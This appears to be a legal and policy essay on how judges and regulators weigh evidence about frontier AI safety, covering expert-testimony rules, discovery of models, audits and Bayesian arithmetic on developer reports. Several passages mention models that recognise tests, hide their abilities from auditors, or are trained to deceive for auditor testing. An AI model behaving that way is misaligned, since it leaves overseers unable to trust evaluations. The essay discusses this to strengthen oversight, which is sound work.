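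Oil refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to make engines run better. In 1973 the EPA ordered them to cut it in stages to an average of 0.5 grams a gallon, under a statute that let it act against additives that "will endanger the public health". Nobody could prove that lead from exhausts was making people ill, because people also absorb lead from food and old paint. Makers of lead additives and petrol sued. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit decided that the EPA had misjudged the science, but the full court upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

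Some of the main evidence against the rule came from the companies. A study sponsored by the chemical company DuPont compared five groups of people in four cities and found no significant link between lead in the air and lead in their bodies. The EPA looked more closely at Los Angeles, the only city with two groups. The air that taxi drivers breathed there had twice as much lead as the air office workers breathed, and the drivers had about 25 per cent more lead in their blood. A scientist at Ethyl, which made the additives, had tested eight children and concluded that they had not swallowed lead dust. The EPA replied that he had not measured other sources of the substance he used as a tracer, and that eight children were too few to represent children in general. The court's majority reviewed these disputes study by study and found the EPA's reasoning rational.

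Chief Judge David Bazelon voted with the majority but thought judges should stay out of such arguments. He called it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review mathematical and scientific evidence, because judges with opposing views would each find plausible but simplistic reasons to prefer one study over another. He wanted courts to insist on a decision process that scientists and the public could scrutinise. He also complained that the EPA's record did not clearly show when the agency had received each piece of evidence and whether anyone had been able to comment on it.

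Judge Harold Leventhal replied that this amounted to giving up. Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them, and he wrote that no judicial review at all would be better than "a charade". He argued that judges could learn enough background to recognise an irrational decision without becoming experts, as they already did in patent cases.

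The vote gives Bazelon some support, since nine judges read the same record and split almost evenly over whether it was good enough. But Leventhal had the better argument about company studies. A judge who checked only the EPA's procedure could not have told whether its reasons for discounting DuPont's study were sound or an excuse. Similarly, if nobody asked how many volunteers took part, a regulator could hold a fair hearing and approve the model in the bioweapon example without being able to tell whether the safety claim was sound.

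### How later law answered them

Bazelon tried his approach later in 1976, in a case about nuclear waste. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, complained that it had been unable to cross-examine witnesses or demand documents when the nuclear regulator adopted a rule on the subject. Bazelon held that the procedures were inadequate. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed him in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (2011), an agency need only follow the procedures the APA requires, except in "extremely compelling circumstances".

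Leventhal's approach lasted better. The hard look that *State Farm* requires is close to what he described, although in *Baltimore Gas*, which arose from the same dispute over nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' scientific predictions. A judge today could overturn the bioweapon approval if the regulator's reasons made no sense, but could not normally order the regulator to let outsiders question the developer's staff.

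Congress could adopt the "science court" that GAO, Congress's auditor, described in a report on the EPA. Opposing sides would argue a scientific dispute in front of a hearing judge and several senior scientists, and the scientists would settle the facts before the agency acted. For frontier AI, the main difficulty would be finding the scientists.

A judge reviewing an agency's decision normally has only the agency's record. In a lawsuit against a developer, the judge oversees the collection of evidence and can get help in several other ways.

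### Screening the experts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear the testimony. They can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives the wrong answer and how widely the field accepts it.

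Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires an expert to have sufficient facts, use a reliable method and apply it reliably to the case. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had left doubts on these points for the jury to weigh. A 2023 amendment clarified that the side calling the expert must first persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement.

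If the developer's head of testing wanted to tell the jury that a four-point gap means the model gives no meaningful help with weapons, the judge could ask how often the test would miss a dangerous model. If nobody had measured that, the judge might let the witness describe the scores but not draw that conclusion. The developer also could not give the jury its system card as proof of its claims, because the hearsay rule generally stops a party from using its own out-of-court statements to prove that what it said is true.

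Rule 702 keeps out bad evidence but doesn't help either side get good evidence, and it can hurt the side that has less. A victim's expert who has never seen the test problems may have too few facts to testify that the problems left out the hardest part of making a weapon. A judge who applies the rule before the developer has handed over its records could exclude the only witness against the developer.

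### The AI-safety expert in Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its promise to remain a nonprofit, and called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly 50 years, as an expert witness. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed three of his four opinions. Russell could testify that AI is a powerful technology, that it poses substantial risks unless people learn to control it better, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite those risks. The judge excluded his fourth opinion, that the risks might become catastrophic.

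Russell had cited other people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Musk's lawyers confirmed that Russell did not adopt the figures as his own. The judge held that an expert may not just pass on what others have said out of court, and that unsupported probabilities could unfairly prejudice the jury.

She was more lenient with Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, who attributed 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. The defendants objected that he had not used an accepted method. But Wazzan had named the four factors behind his estimate and explained how they led to it, so she let the jury hear it and left the defendants to challenge his choice of factors. An AI-safety expert who worked out an estimate and could defend each step might therefore succeed where Russell, who borrowed his figures, failed. In the suit to halt frontier development, the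 nonprofit groups can quote Dario Amodei's 25 per cent figure against Anthropic because he runs the company, but an expert who only repeated it would add nothing.

At the trial, the judge barred Russell from discussing any catastrophe or extinction. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI", she told the lawyers, according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*. But Russell told the jury about cybersecurity threats and AI systems that pursue the wrong aims. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* points out that this testimony did not show that OpenAI had broken a specific commitment. The judge had not required him to study OpenAI's safety practices, which was reasonable in a dispute about a charity's purpose. A victim suing over one model would need an expert who had examined that model.

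The judge's rulings on outside reviews may matter more to developers. A law firm had investigated Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not objected to the company's restructuring. She let OpenAI's witnesses say that the company had consulted lawyers and negotiated with the two states, but she did not let them say what the law firm or the states had concluded. Nobody from either attorney general's office was going to testify, so Musk's lawyers would have had no one to cross-examine.

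By the same reasoning, a developer might not be able to tell a jury that METR had judged its model low-risk unless someone from METR testified. A finding by the federal testing centre would be easier to admit, because the hearsay rule has an exception for trustworthy findings from official investigations.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers. If the developer had graded its volunteers' work that way, the 30 and 26 per cent figures would be AI output too. Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on such scores, but it does not clearly cover a technician who prints them out without knowing how the grader works.

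A proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by applying the same reliability test to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The version that Furman's committee discussed in May 2026 would ordinarily require the party to bring an expert. Judges would consider whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, whether the other side and outside evaluators could access it, and whether anyone could reproduce the output. If nobody could explain how the system reached its results, the judge should usually exclude the output, unless an expert could show how the developer had trained the system and that it rarely made mistakes.

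A judge could usefully ask the same questions about any safety test. But the committee decided not to advance the rule, which is now more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Some commenters on the draft thought there was no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem was already arising in criminal cases. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

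### Experts who answer to the judge

Each side in a lawsuit normally pays experts who agree with it. Under Rule 706, a judge can appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question before the trial and cross-examine during it. Few judges do. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, reported in 1993 that about one in five of the federal trial judges it surveyed had ever appointed one, and more than half of those had done so just once. When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome almost always matched the expert's advice, so a judge who appoints one may be choosing whom to defer to.

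In 1996, the judge handling thousands of federal lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to assess whether the implants caused disease. The scientists took about two years and found no good evidence that the implants did. The women's lawyers objected that one of the scientists had financial dealings with a defendant company, but the judge let the panel's evidence stand. A two-year delay might be tolerable in a suit over a past attack, but in a suit to stop an AI model's release, the model would probably be obsolete before the panel reported.

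A judge can also delegate some work to a special master, such as settling hundreds of arguments about documents. A master with a background in machine learning could decide which versions and logs of a model the developer has to produce. But the judge must decide anew any factual finding that a party disputes, so the judge often still has to resolve the technical question. Masters are also rare, and the Federal Judicial Center found appointments in roughly two out of every 1,000 civil cases.

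A technical adviser explains the subject to the judge in private, much like a specialist law clerk. This is quick and fairly cheap, but the parties usually cannot cross-examine the adviser, so they may never learn of a mistake.

Tutorials avoid this problem because both sides take part. Judges often hold them in patent cases. In 2018 Judge William Alsup asked for one on climate science in San Francisco and Oakland's lawsuit against five oil companies. Chevron's lawyer accepted the main conclusions of the United Nations' climate panel, which removed much of the expected argument. A tutorial on AI testing could probably get both sides to agree on what a confidence interval is, but it would not help much with evidence that only the developer has seen.

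### Seeing the developer's evidence

The other side has to obtain that evidence through discovery, in which each party must hand over relevant material. A developer worried about its trade secrets can ask for a protective order, which limits who can see them and how they can be used. San Francisco's federal court has a model order for sensitive cases that lets outside experts read a company's source code on a secured computer with no internet connection. The company can object to a particular expert beforehand.

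This works less well for an AI model, because an expert can learn very little from reading its billions of numerical weights. The expert needs to run the model, which may require expensive hardware and the developer's own software.

Records of how people used a model are easier to hand over. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to newspapers suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI objected that nearly all of the conversations were irrelevant and that the order threatened its users' privacy, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. In a lawsuit over safety, such a sample would show how the model behaved with real users, which a test cannot do if the model detects that it is being tested.

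Protective orders also restrict the sharing of information outside the lawsuit. An expert who finds a dangerous flaw under such an order usually cannot warn a regulator without permission, so a judge in a safety case should provide for such warnings from the start.

A party can also ask the judge to seal evidence from the public. In a dispute over evidence about Musk's personal life, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused most of the sealing requests and let him redact a single sentence. There is a much stronger case for sealing problems that test someone's ability to make a biological weapon. But the victim's expert should still see them, because the judge could not identify any flaws in them alone.

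### When the developer withholds evidence

If a developer disobeys an order to produce its test problems, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37 allows the judge to treat the disputed point as proved against it. If the developer has lost electronic records, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the developer meant to deprive the other side of them. A Federal Judicial Center study published in 2011 found motions over lost or destroyed evidence in only about 0.15 per cent of federal civil cases.

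A developer's refusal to produce its test problems is weaker evidence that it is hiding something if it also had an innocent reason to refuse. Suppose 80 per cent of developers with something to hide would refuse, and 60 per cent of those with nothing to hide would also refuse because they feared a leak. A judge who initially thought the two groups equally common could be only 57 per cent confident that a developer who refused was hiding something. If a good protective order removed most of the danger of a leak, perhaps only 20 per cent of developers with nothing to hide would still refuse, and the judge's confidence could rise to 80 per cent. Judges should therefore offer a protective order before drawing conclusions from a refusal.

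An inference from missing records does not help if the developer never ran the test. Legislators can address this by putting the burden of proof on the company. Under the Clean Air Act, car manufacturers that wanted an extra year to meet strict emission limits had to establish that the necessary technology was not available. The EPA refused the extra year in 1972 because it could not make that finding from the manufacturers' information. Leventhal's opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) sent the decision back because the EPA had not adequately supported its own prediction that the companies could comply. Bazelon agreed with the result but admitted that he did not know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations" to judge the agency's statistics.

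An AI law could make the developer prove that its model is safe, as drug companies must for a new drug, but a regulator that found the evidence unconvincing would still have to explain why.

Judges are reluctant to shift the burden of proof themselves. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), parents challenged a school district's plan for their disabled son's education. The Supreme Court left the burden on the parents, even though schools have more information and expertise. It did so partly because Congress had given parents other help, including the right to see the school's records and get an independent evaluation.

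### Running the bioweapon test again

Suppose the judge in the victim's lawsuit decides that someone has to repeat the developer's test. The developer may have changed the model, its instructions and its safeguards several times since the attack. The victim's lawyers would need an early court order to preserve the version the attacker used and, if different, the version originally tested. Even the same version gives different answers to the same question, so the experts could expect similar success rates but not the same result on each attempt.

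An ordinary customer account would not be enough, because the safeguards might block the test problems. The expert would need a version of the model without those safeguards, the instructions the original volunteers received, and permission to try other prompts and train the model further. If people with only a search engine solve 26 per cent of the problems, the expert would also need about 330 volunteers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of ten percentage points. Few victims could pay for that, so the judge might have to make the developer pay for a court-appointed expert to run the test.

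Judges would find it difficult to get an expert who is both qualified and independent. A rival developer's staff would know how to run the test but would have a commercial interest in the result. METR has the experience but needs developers to keep giving it access, and the federal testing centre is small and close to the White House. Many university researchers are more independent, though some depend on developers for grants or free use of models, or hope to work for them.

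When Judge Amit Mehta set up a technical committee in 2025 to help enforce his ruling against Google's search monopoly, he excluded people who had recently worked for Google or a competitor. A similar rule would be workable for AI, but banning people with any tie to AI developers would exclude almost everyone who has tested a frontier model.

The judge could reduce the problem by dividing the work among experts. A statistician with no connection to AI can check the numbers. To assess whether the testers drew out the model's full capabilities, the judge could appoint two experts with ties to different companies, require both to disclose those ties, and let the lawyers cross-examine each about any disagreement.

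## Which documents should earn weight, and how much

Few regulators or judges will be able to rerun a developer's test with hundreds of volunteers, so most will have to rely on documents. Policy experts disagree about whose documents to trust.

### Four views on whom to trust

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues for trusting developers. He writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not yet release its Mythos model to the public, because its own tests showed that the model could find and exploit security flaws throughout the economy. Instead, it let a small group of companies use Mythos to strengthen their defences. No government ordered these steps. Lyons concludes that companies know their own models best and have commercial and reputational reasons to police themselves when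 the stakes are high. Lawsuits reinforce those reasons, and industry standards can develop from the results.

He expects government approval to do worse. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so researchers can measure its risks, but nobody can list everything a language model might do. A certificate of safety would therefore give false comfort. Approval would also be too expensive for a start-up, though not for Anthropic or OpenAI.

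Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), offers some support for the point about reputation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that other companies then take more interest in those practices. But he does not think reputation is enough, and he wants laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory rules that include independent assessment and tests a model must pass before release. Lyons suspects that established companies welcome regulation because it keeps out competitors. That may well be true, but anyone who distrusts the companies' motives when they ask for rules can hardly trust them when they vouch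 for their own models.

His argument about uncertainty also counts against developers. If companies with full access to their models cannot predict how those models will fail, a company's assurance may give as much false comfort as a government certificate.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, takes a "trust but verify" approach that credits developers for their expertise but ensures that others can confirm their claims. The report notes that developers can disclose only what they know, and that developers alone do not fully understand the risks of their models. It also describes industries that hid what they knew. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. The report does not accuse AI developers of similar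 motives, but the example shows that the best-informed party may mislead everyone else for years.

The main weakness of this approach so far is that California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, but the law gives no state office the power to test a model. They acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its model evaluation system.

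Others would make the developer prove safety first. *Taking control* (2023) proposes banning AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer provides evidence that it is safe. It objects that company safety frameworks reverse the burden of proof, because they let development continue until a danger has appeared. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) would have regulators set an acceptable level of risk for each kind of harm. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock and 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons.

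No developer can currently demonstrate a risk as low as 1 in 100,000. Wasil and colleagues wanted evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour, but acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings could not yet meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Their rule might therefore stop development in practice. Supporters of *Taking control* would probably accept that, since they think a company should not run a dangerous experiment it cannot show is safe.

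The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about the government's judgment. After the Fable shutdown, it complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The government had relied on verbal evidence and published no expert report. Cato dislikes the FDA's approval process but thinks an informal one is even worse, because companies cannot trace or dispute its decisions. It wants Congress to require the government to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

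Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, makes the same complaint about "unspecified criteria" but wants the government to do more. Under its proposed federal law, the government would check developers itself and could gradually hand the work to private firms it approved, while keeping the power to act if those firms failed. Cato's objection is strong against secret decisions but much weaker against an agency that publishes its tests and reasons. Cato also does not say who should check developers' claims if the government does not.

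### What they disagree about

None of these writers denies that developers know the most about their models, but they disagree about how much outsiders could add. Lyons thinks they could add little, because nobody can foresee the remaining dangers. Bommasani and colleagues think outsiders would find some of those dangers, since thousands of researchers with different backgrounds and no commercial ties to the developer are willing to look. The incidents of 2026 support Bommasani and colleagues. METR's staff found weaknesses in developers' monitoring that the developers had missed, although they needed access to the companies' internal systems.

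They also disagree about which mistake is worse. Lyons and Cato worry most about blocking a safe model, which deprives people of its benefits and may protect large companies from competition. *Taking control* mainly emphasizes the risk of allowing a dangerous one. Both sides could be right about different harms. A chatbot that invents a legal citation does limited damage, and the company can correct it, but a pathogen can't be recalled once it has been released.

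Accountability is the other point of dispute. Lyons relies on courts to make developers pay for the harm they cause. That works only if the company can afford to pay for the harm and victims can show which model caused it. Wasil and colleagues want developers to answer to a regulator before anything goes wrong, while Cato wants the regulator to answer to Congress and the courts.

A bill that Anthropic drafted in October 2026 tries to address both concerns. The Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it would have to present its evidence in court. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, welcomes a test that courts can enforce, but notes that a company may set a standard it can meet. Anthropic has not published the full draft, so outsiders cannot tell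 who would have the burden of proof or what "imminent" means.

### Borrowing the Skidmore factors

A regulator can often avoid choosing between these views by judging the quality of each document. Courts already do this under *Skidmore*, where the weight they give an agency's reading of a statute depends on how thorough, well reasoned, consistent and persuasive that reading is.

*Skidmore* concerned the views of a public official, which the Supreme Court called "a body of experience and informed judgment" (FindLaw text). It does not apply to private companies, and a developer has a product to sell as well as experience. Judging a system card by the *Skidmore* factors is therefore only an analogy, which no court has to follow. Even an agency's test results fall under the separate rules for findings of fact. The analogy is still useful because a document earns weight under *Skidmore* by persuading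 the reader.

Judges have sometimes given company documents weight without checking whether the documents deserved it. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies became symbols of compliance with discrimination law, first within companies and then in the courts. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* examined federal opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such policies and procedures without examining them. A judge could easily make the same mistake with a safety framework by noting that a developer has one without asking what it requires.

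The bioweapon report does poorly on the *Skidmore* factors. It is not thorough, because the developer never tested trained biologists. Its reasoning is incomplete, because it does not justify the ten-point threshold. To judge consistency, a regulator would compare it with the developer's earlier reports. If the threshold had been five points until the month before release, the developer would need to explain the change. But consistency should count for less with AI than with a statute, because a developer ought to change its tests as models improve, so a regulator should worry mainly about changes the developer does not explain.

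A long report can still leave out the most important facts. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. For this reason and others, AI documents need five further checks:

- **Raw data.** The reader should be able to see individual results, including those the developer left out of its analysis.
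- **Reproducibility.** Someone else should be able to run the test and get a similar result.
- **Negative results.** The document should include the tests that went badly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld such findings.
- **Independence.** The reader should know who chose the testers, who paid them and who could edit their report.
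- **Current version.** The tests should cover the model, tools and safeguards that people are using now.

Most of these checks can partly make up for one another. For example, a regulator might accept a less independent tester if it could see all the raw data. The last check is different because a regulator would learn very little from even an excellent audit of the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically after an important change, such as a new tool or a looser filter.

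### How the documents compare

| Document | Weight as evidence that a model is safe | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Very little | Shows what the developer promised | Contains no evidence about a particular model |
| System card | Some, and more for alarming results than reassuring ones | Covers many tests of a named model | The developer chooses the tests and what to print |
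| Safety case | Moderate if the evidence is available, otherwise little | Lets the reader check each step of the argument | The evidence usually comes from the developer |
| Outside audit | Anything from little to substantial, depending on access | Someone else has examined the claims | The developer often chooses the auditor and can redact the report |
| Agency's own tests | Substantial if the agency publishes its methods and reasons | The agency has no product to sell | The agency may lack staff or face political pressure |

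System cards tend to miss what happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is trying to become an evaluator inside AI companies, so it benefits if others accept this argument, but the incident does support it. A reader should not treat a system card for a public model as evidence about how the company uses its models internally.

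Developers could improve on system cards without running new tests. Buhl and colleagues suggest that early safety cases simply spell out the arguments that system cards and frameworks leave implicit. A reader could then find the gaps. The argument might turn out weaker than the developer had hoped, but the regulator could rely on what remained.

Audits vary widely in quality, and Brundage and colleagues divide them into four levels. A lowest-level audit usually lasts a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company says. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but not deliberate concealment. At the second level, auditors spend months with the company, interview staff and rerun a sample of its tests, so they can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results. They can still miss a training run the company never mentioned. The two highest levels are meant to detect deception,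 but neither was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

They estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and at least $1 million at the second, which they recommend for the leading developers in the near term. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and stand to benefit from more auditing, which makes their frank account of what audits miss more credible.

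Their third level requires the money to come from someone other than the company under audit. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture would fail that requirement. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture's findings should therefore get less weight than METR's on independence, although its greater resources may let it check more. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

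People also move between evaluating AI developers and working for them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The report discloses both moves, and neither is evidence of bias. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before anyone can switch.

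An agency's own tests could deserve the most weight, but only if others can read the results. Outsiders can judge a secret finding only by the agency's reputation, so accepting it would be deference. OpenAI has proposed making the federal testing centre the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replies that the duties listed in the plan have to be carried out in order, and that the plan doesn't state their prerequisites. For instance, someone must decide how to make tests comparable before a regulator can make good use of comparable test reports.

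### What a report and an audit add

Some invented numbers show how much more a good audit can be worth than a developer's report. Suppose a regulator starts out 80 per cent confident that a model is safe. Developers issue a reassuring report for 95 per cent of safe models, but also for 60 per cent of unsafe ones, because their tests often miss the danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the regulator's confidence after reading such a report:

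(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.76 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 86 per cent

Now suppose the regulator has an audit instead. The auditor runs its own tests and passes 90 per cent of safe models but only 15 per cent of unsafe ones:

(0.80 × 0.90) ÷ (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.15) = 0.72 ÷ 0.75 = 96 per cent

The auditor wrongly fails more safe models than the developer does, but its approval is much stronger evidence of safety. A safe model is six times as likely as an unsafe one to pass the audit, but only about 1.6 times as likely to get a good report from the developer. A good developer report is of little use to the regulator because nearly every model would get one.

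If the regulator has both documents, applying the formula twice gives 97 per cent. This assumes that an unsafe model that fooled the developer is no more likely than any other unsafe model to fool the auditor, which is wrong if the auditor reused the developer's tests. A model that hid its abilities the first time would probably do so again, and test problems that left out the hardest part of making a weapon would still leave it out.

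Suppose an auditor reruns the developer's tests and confirms a favourable report for 98 per cent of safe models and 90 per cent of unsafe ones. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 models, 800 of them safe.

| What the regulator has | Safe models with this result | Unsafe models with this result | Confidence that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good report | 760 | 120 | 86% |
| Good audit with new tests | 720 | 30 | 96% |
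| Both, with unrelated errors | 684 | 18 | 97% |
| Good report, confirmed by rerunning the same tests | 745 | 108 | 87% |

The second check adds only one percentage point when the auditor reuses the tests. It might still catch fraud or bad arithmetic, but it would rarely catch a bad test. A regulator who treated the two documents as independent would think the chance of danger was under 3 per cent, when it was about 13 per cent.

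Safety engineers have studied this problem in other software. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a case that combined a series of failure-free tests with a mathematical proof that the software matched its specification. If the specification was wrong, the standard for judging the tests was more likely to be wrong too. In one plausible example, adding the second kind of evidence cut the remaining doubt to a third, but in other examples a completely favourable second result reduced confidence overall.

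A favourable result can sometimes give reason to doubt the test that produced it. If a model refused every one of 10,000 dangerous requests, a regulator might suspect that the model had recognised the test. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

Nobody has measured the error rates in the example for frontier models, but a regulator could estimate an auditor's error rates. Wasil and colleagues suggest testing developers' methods on a set of 100 models, some of which researchers have trained to deceive. A regulator could test auditors on a similar set. If an auditor passed 15 of every 100 dangerous models, the regulator would have a basis for the 15 per cent figure, at least for dangers like those the researchers had planted.

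The result also depends on the starting figure of 80 per cent. A regulator who began at 50 per cent would be only 86 per cent confident after a good audit, about the same as the first regulator after reading the developer's report. Someone who shares Lyons's view of developers will start higher than someone who agrees with *Taking control*, so the same document may satisfy one but not the other.

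### How much confidence is enough

The confidence a regulator needs depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that blocking a safe model would cost society $100 million, and that releasing an unsafe one would cost $300 million on average. The regulator should allow the release if it is more than 75 per cent confident that the model is safe, because 300 ÷ (300 + 100) = 0.75. The developer's report would be enough to meet that threshold.

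If an unsafe release would cost $1 billion, the regulator would need to be 91 per cent confident, so it should ask for the audit. If it would cost $100 billion, the regulator would need to be 99.9 per cent confident, which the report and the audit could not justify even if their errors were unrelated. With the same documents, a regulator could reasonably accept the report in the first case and reject both in the third.

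The limit Wasil and colleagues suggest for biological weapons, a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, is just as demanding. Suppose an unsafe model has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a catastrophe, and after a good audit the regulator still thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that the model is unsafe. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 in 2,500, or 40 times the limit. Getting below the limit would take the developer's report and three good audits by auditors with different blind spots, which is unlikely with so few qualified evaluators.

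A regulator in this position could allow a phased release instead of a full release or a ban. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that making developers demonstrate safety could encourage them to release models this way. Suppose the regulator let only a few hundred vetted laboratories use the model at first. That might cut the average cost of an unsafe release from $100 billion to $1 billion, and the benefit of a safe one from $100 million to $50 million. The regulator would then need to be about 95 per cent confident that the model was safe, and the audit would provide just enough evidence for that.
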